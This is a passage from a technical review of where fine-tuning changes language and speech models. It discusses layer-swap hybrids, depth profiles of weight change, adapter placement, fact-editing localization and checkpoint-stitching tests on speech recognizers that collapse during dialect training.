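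It is also unclear why a harmless swap should show that the middle layers hold new knowledge. In the code model, the middle layers stood out because swapping them changed the behaviour. If swapping the middle layers of OLMo 2 does not change its exam score, the simplest reading is that the two versions of those layers are interchangeable for exam questions. A test on which SFT makes a large difference would be more informative. The paper uses one elsewhere, the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but its swap results cover six other benchmarks.

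### The layers that change most

By other measures, the largest changes were near the output. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B on a further dataset, the change in each layer's attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. They also scored the similarity of the base and SFT models' internal states, with 1 meaning the same geometry. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. The code model's weights, by contrast, had changed almost evenly across its layers.

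If so, the profile might reveal more about how gradients flow than about what the upper layers do. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded each model's states on 290 fixed inputs before and after fine-tuning, measured the change at seven depths, and fitted a line:

change(d) = αd + β, where d runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output

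A positive α means that the states changed more towards the output. It was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs.

The control, called equal-step, rescales each layer's update after every optimizer step so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001 in every layer

The direction of each update stays the same, but upper layers no longer take larger steps than lower ones. If α were only a result of step size, it should now vanish. These are the slopes for four small models that Billa trained further on predicting the next token:

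| Model | Attention and MLP within a layer | α, ordinary training | α, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | one after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | one after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | side by side | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | side by side | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope survived in three models and disappeared in Pythia. Results from larger models did not fit the idea that the slope depends on whether the MLP reads the state after attention has added its share. With equal steps, α was 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and only 0.099 in OPT-1.3B. When Billa trained the four small models with SimCSE, a method for producing sentence vectors, the slope under equal steps was negative in all of them. Billa attributes this to SimCSE sending almost no signal to the early layers, where the rescaling amplifies what little arrives into noise. Billa concludes that the depth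 profile has several causes, whose weight depends on the model's design, size and training goal.

A slope that remains after the control still doesn't show that the important changes happened in the upper layers. The state at a given depth includes the contributions of every layer below it, so equally large changes in all layers can add up towards the output, though the Pythia-160m result shows that they don't have to. The ordinary runs in the table also reduced the learning rate by 5% per layer from top to bottom, which by itself favours a positive slope, although Billa found positive slopes with a uniform learning rate too.

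Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are good places to train. The test compared LoRA adapters in those layers with adapters in randomly chosen layers, using the same number of trainable parameters. In Mamba, which is not a transformer, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT, an older transformer, the random layers did better on two of three training goals. Adapters in all layers usually did best.

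### Where to train and where to swap

Zhao and colleagues also ran a training test, which produced much larger effects than their swaps. They divided each model's layers into fifths, trained adapters only in selected fifths, and measured accuracy on GSM8K word problems. On OLMo 2 7B, training adapters in the second fifth from the input gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for adapters in all layers. The 13B model did best with adapters in the middle three fifths (30%, against 27% for all layers and 22% for the first fifth alone). The 32B model did best with the second and third fifths (32%, against 29% for all layers and 25% for the first fifth alone).

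With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of such a comparison is about 1.5 points, so the 9.5-point gain on the 7B model is well above sampling noise. The 3-point gains are only about two standard errors, and that doesn't account for choosing the best of several patterns after seeing the results. The best pattern also differed between models. For the 7B model, it lay between 20% and 40% of the depth, which is below the midpoint, though Zhao and colleagues call everything from 20% to 80% the middle.

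Even a reliable gain of this kind does not locate an existing change. Let θ(S) be the model that results when training may change only the layers S, and let H(S) be the hybrid that takes the layers S from a donor trained in all its layers. The two experiments then measure

Training test: score of θ(S)

Swap test: score of H(S)

θ(S) and H(S) use the same S but have different weights, because the chosen layers in θ(S) learned to do the whole job, while those in H(S) learned only their part of it. The training test therefore shows where a change could work, and the swap test shows where one particular training run made it. The results are guaranteed to agree only if S includes every layer.

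Training adapters in every layer could match the middle-only solution by leaving those outside the middle layers at zero, provided each middle layer had the same adapter capacity. If the all-layer run scores lower, training did not find that solution, perhaps because the learning rate was unsuitable or because the run overfit the training problems. The lower score doesn't show which layers produced the all-layer run's improvements. Zhao and colleagues also varied the adapters' capacity to keep the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant, so higher capacity in fewer layers may explain some of the middle-only run's gain.

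The best place to train also depends on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B, or in all layers. For new words attached to familiar concepts, training the early quarter worked almost as well as training all layers, with 97.2% and 99.7% correct on direct questions. For new facts, training the early quarter reached 32.4% and the late quarter 52.1%, while training all layers reached 89.6%. The middle quarter was the best single region for applying new cause-and-effect rules to unfamiliar cases, at 68.0%, but training all layers reached 80.2%.

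All-layer training generalized best for each of the five kinds of material in the study, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' test. But adapters on the early layers alone were better at withholding a new word meaning where it didn't apply, doing so in 68.0% of cases, compared with 39.7% for all layers. Most of these patterns remained when Ramnauth and Scassellati matched the number of trainable parameters. Across five models, however, the choice of model explained more of the variation in the profiles (34%) than the kind of material did (25%).

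### What editing experiments add

The same issue had come up earlier in fact editing, where *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that the main editing method's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little to predict. But tracing also added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance for the other methods and goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. The proposed explanation is that many layers can store a fact, although only some do.

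Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even a comparison with random locations can mislead. They used a probe to select the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads usually did little. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. In a further test, editing a single head was enough for 5 of 24 heads chosen at random. The first comparison therefore showed where a simple edit works, but not necessarily where the model represents truth.

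In these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the information was stored. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) controlled the location by teaching a model invented facts through known sets of parameters. They then compared two routes for making the model forget those facts, its own weights and a LoRA adapter. Their localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but knowing the site did not help in choosing the route. The adapter was the better route for 35 of 36 facts, and the storage site matched the better route for only 17. If about half the facts were stored in each place, a match near one half is expected, because one route was nearly always better.

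Localization can sometimes help training. In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), choosing the trainable parameters by localization gave better results than choosing them at random or training all of them. The best results came from estimating in advance what the parameters would look like after training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) hypothesizes that localization should help with factual tasks because they rely mainly on MLPs, whose role shifts little during training, so a map of the original model stays accurate. It should help less with skills that depend on attention, because these can move to other components and leave the map out of date.

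### Speech recognizers that broke and recovered

The difference Zhao and colleagues studied was too small to locate. In Wang and colleagues' speech recognizers, the difference was enormous, but much of it may have come from layers that were no longer compatible. Each recognizer has a speech encoder, which stayed frozen, and a language model that writes the transcript. They trained the language model on five Chinese dialects for 391 updates, using 640 recordings per update. The collapse came within the first ten updates, less than 3% of the training.

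Let P be the pretrained model and Fₜ the model after t updates, each with layers 1 to L. In a forward hybrid, P supplies layers 1 to n and Fₜ the rest. In a reverse hybrid, the roles are exchanged. The researchers scored each hybrid by its character error rate,

CER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct transcript

An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%. Extra characters can push the rate higher, but only to about 200%, because the researchers stopped each transcript at twice the correct length. After three updates at the middle learning rate, Qwen3-ASR transcribed a ten-character Hakka sentence as twenty characters that repeated the words for "today" and "only", an error rate of 200%. A hybrid could therefore lower the rate from 200% to 100% by writing less nonsense, without recognizing any more speech.

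The course of the collapse depended on the model and the learning rate. The table gives the outcome of each run and the update between the second and the ninth at which the error rate was highest:

| Model | Layers | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 28 | mild decline and recovery, update 4 | collapse and recovery, update 3 | lasting failure, update 6 |
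| FireRed-LLM | 28 | no collapse, update 5 | collapse and recovery, update 5 | lasting failure, update 7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 36 | mild decline and recovery, update 5 | lasting failure, update 6 | lasting failure, update 8 |

The hybrids followed the same pattern. At the lowest learning rate, the error rate varied fairly smoothly with the position of the cut, especially in FireRed-LLM. Near the worst point of a collapse, it varied strongly, at depths that differed between models and updates. The curves then smoothed out as recognition recovered.

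### Faulty layers or a bad fit

A hybrid can fail even if the two models it combines behave identically. If someone consistently renumbered the channels of the residual stream throughout a copy of a working model, the copy would give the same answers as the original. But hybrids of the two would fail at every interior cut, for the same reason that separately trained image networks can't be joined directly.

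Ten updates of fine-tuning don't renumber channels, but they can alter what lower layers write and what upper layers expect to read. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe their curves as evidence of incompatibility between checkpoints. When the fine-tuned model itself is broken, the two hybrids at a given cut can come out in four ways:

| Forward hybrid (P below, Fₜ above) | Reverse hybrid (Fₜ below, P above) | Likely reading |
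|---|---|---|
| works | fails | the fault is below the cut |
| fails | works | the fault is above the cut |
| works | works | the fault appears only when both parts come from Fₜ |
| fails | fails | both parts are faulty, or the parts do not fit together |

The last row is ambiguous, but comparing the hybrids with the endpoints helps to resolve it. If both endpoints transcribe well and a hybrid of them fails, the cause is probably a bad fit between the halves rather than a fault in either one. If a hybrid is clearly worse than the broken endpoint (overshoot), something must have gone wrong at the join or in how the two parts interact. The limit of about 200% can hide overshoot, because a hybrid can't do much worse than an endpoint that is already near the limit.

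The next check is a control task, which the speech experiment lacks because Wang and colleagues tested the hybrids only on dialects. Standard Mandarin would be the obvious control, but in the severe collapses the fine-tuned models lost their Mandarin as well. A control has to be a task both checkpoints still do well, such as predicting ordinary written text, if that ability survived.

An experimenter can also try to repair the join with a simple linear map between the two halves. If the hybrid then works, the lower half probably kept the information, but in a form the upper half couldn't use. The map needs the same precautions as the connectors for image networks, including a self-stitch control, and fitting it to internal states on unrelated recordings would be safest.

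A related check is to copy states at only some positions, so that the recipient has to combine the donor's states with its own. When Laubrock gave the OLMo 2 base model the SFT model's layer-16 states only for the positions after the statement, the base model judged negated statements as well as the SFT model did. This would be unlikely if the base model couldn't use those states, so a bad fit between the models probably doesn't explain the negation results. The same test on a collapsing speech recognizer would require positions where one of the two models still produces useful states.

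Training also changed the embeddings, the final normalization and the output head, and the hybrid formulas do not specify which checkpoint these parts come from. Comparing the forward hybrid at n = L with the pretrained model would show any effect they have.

Finally, the hybrids of the first ten updates locate at most the collapse, not the change that fine-tuning eventually makes. The two models that collapsed and recovered at the middle learning rate learned the dialects, but their Mandarin remained worse than before. Wang and colleagues tested whether the collapse had caused this lasting loss. They left a second copy of each model unchanged for the first ten updates, then moved it along a scaled-down version of the original run's path before returning it to ordinary training. The copies avoided the severe collapse, yet their Mandarin later deteriorated towards the same level. A better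 way to locate that loss, or the dialect learning itself, would be to stitch the pretrained model to a checkpoint from late in training, when both can transcribe speech.
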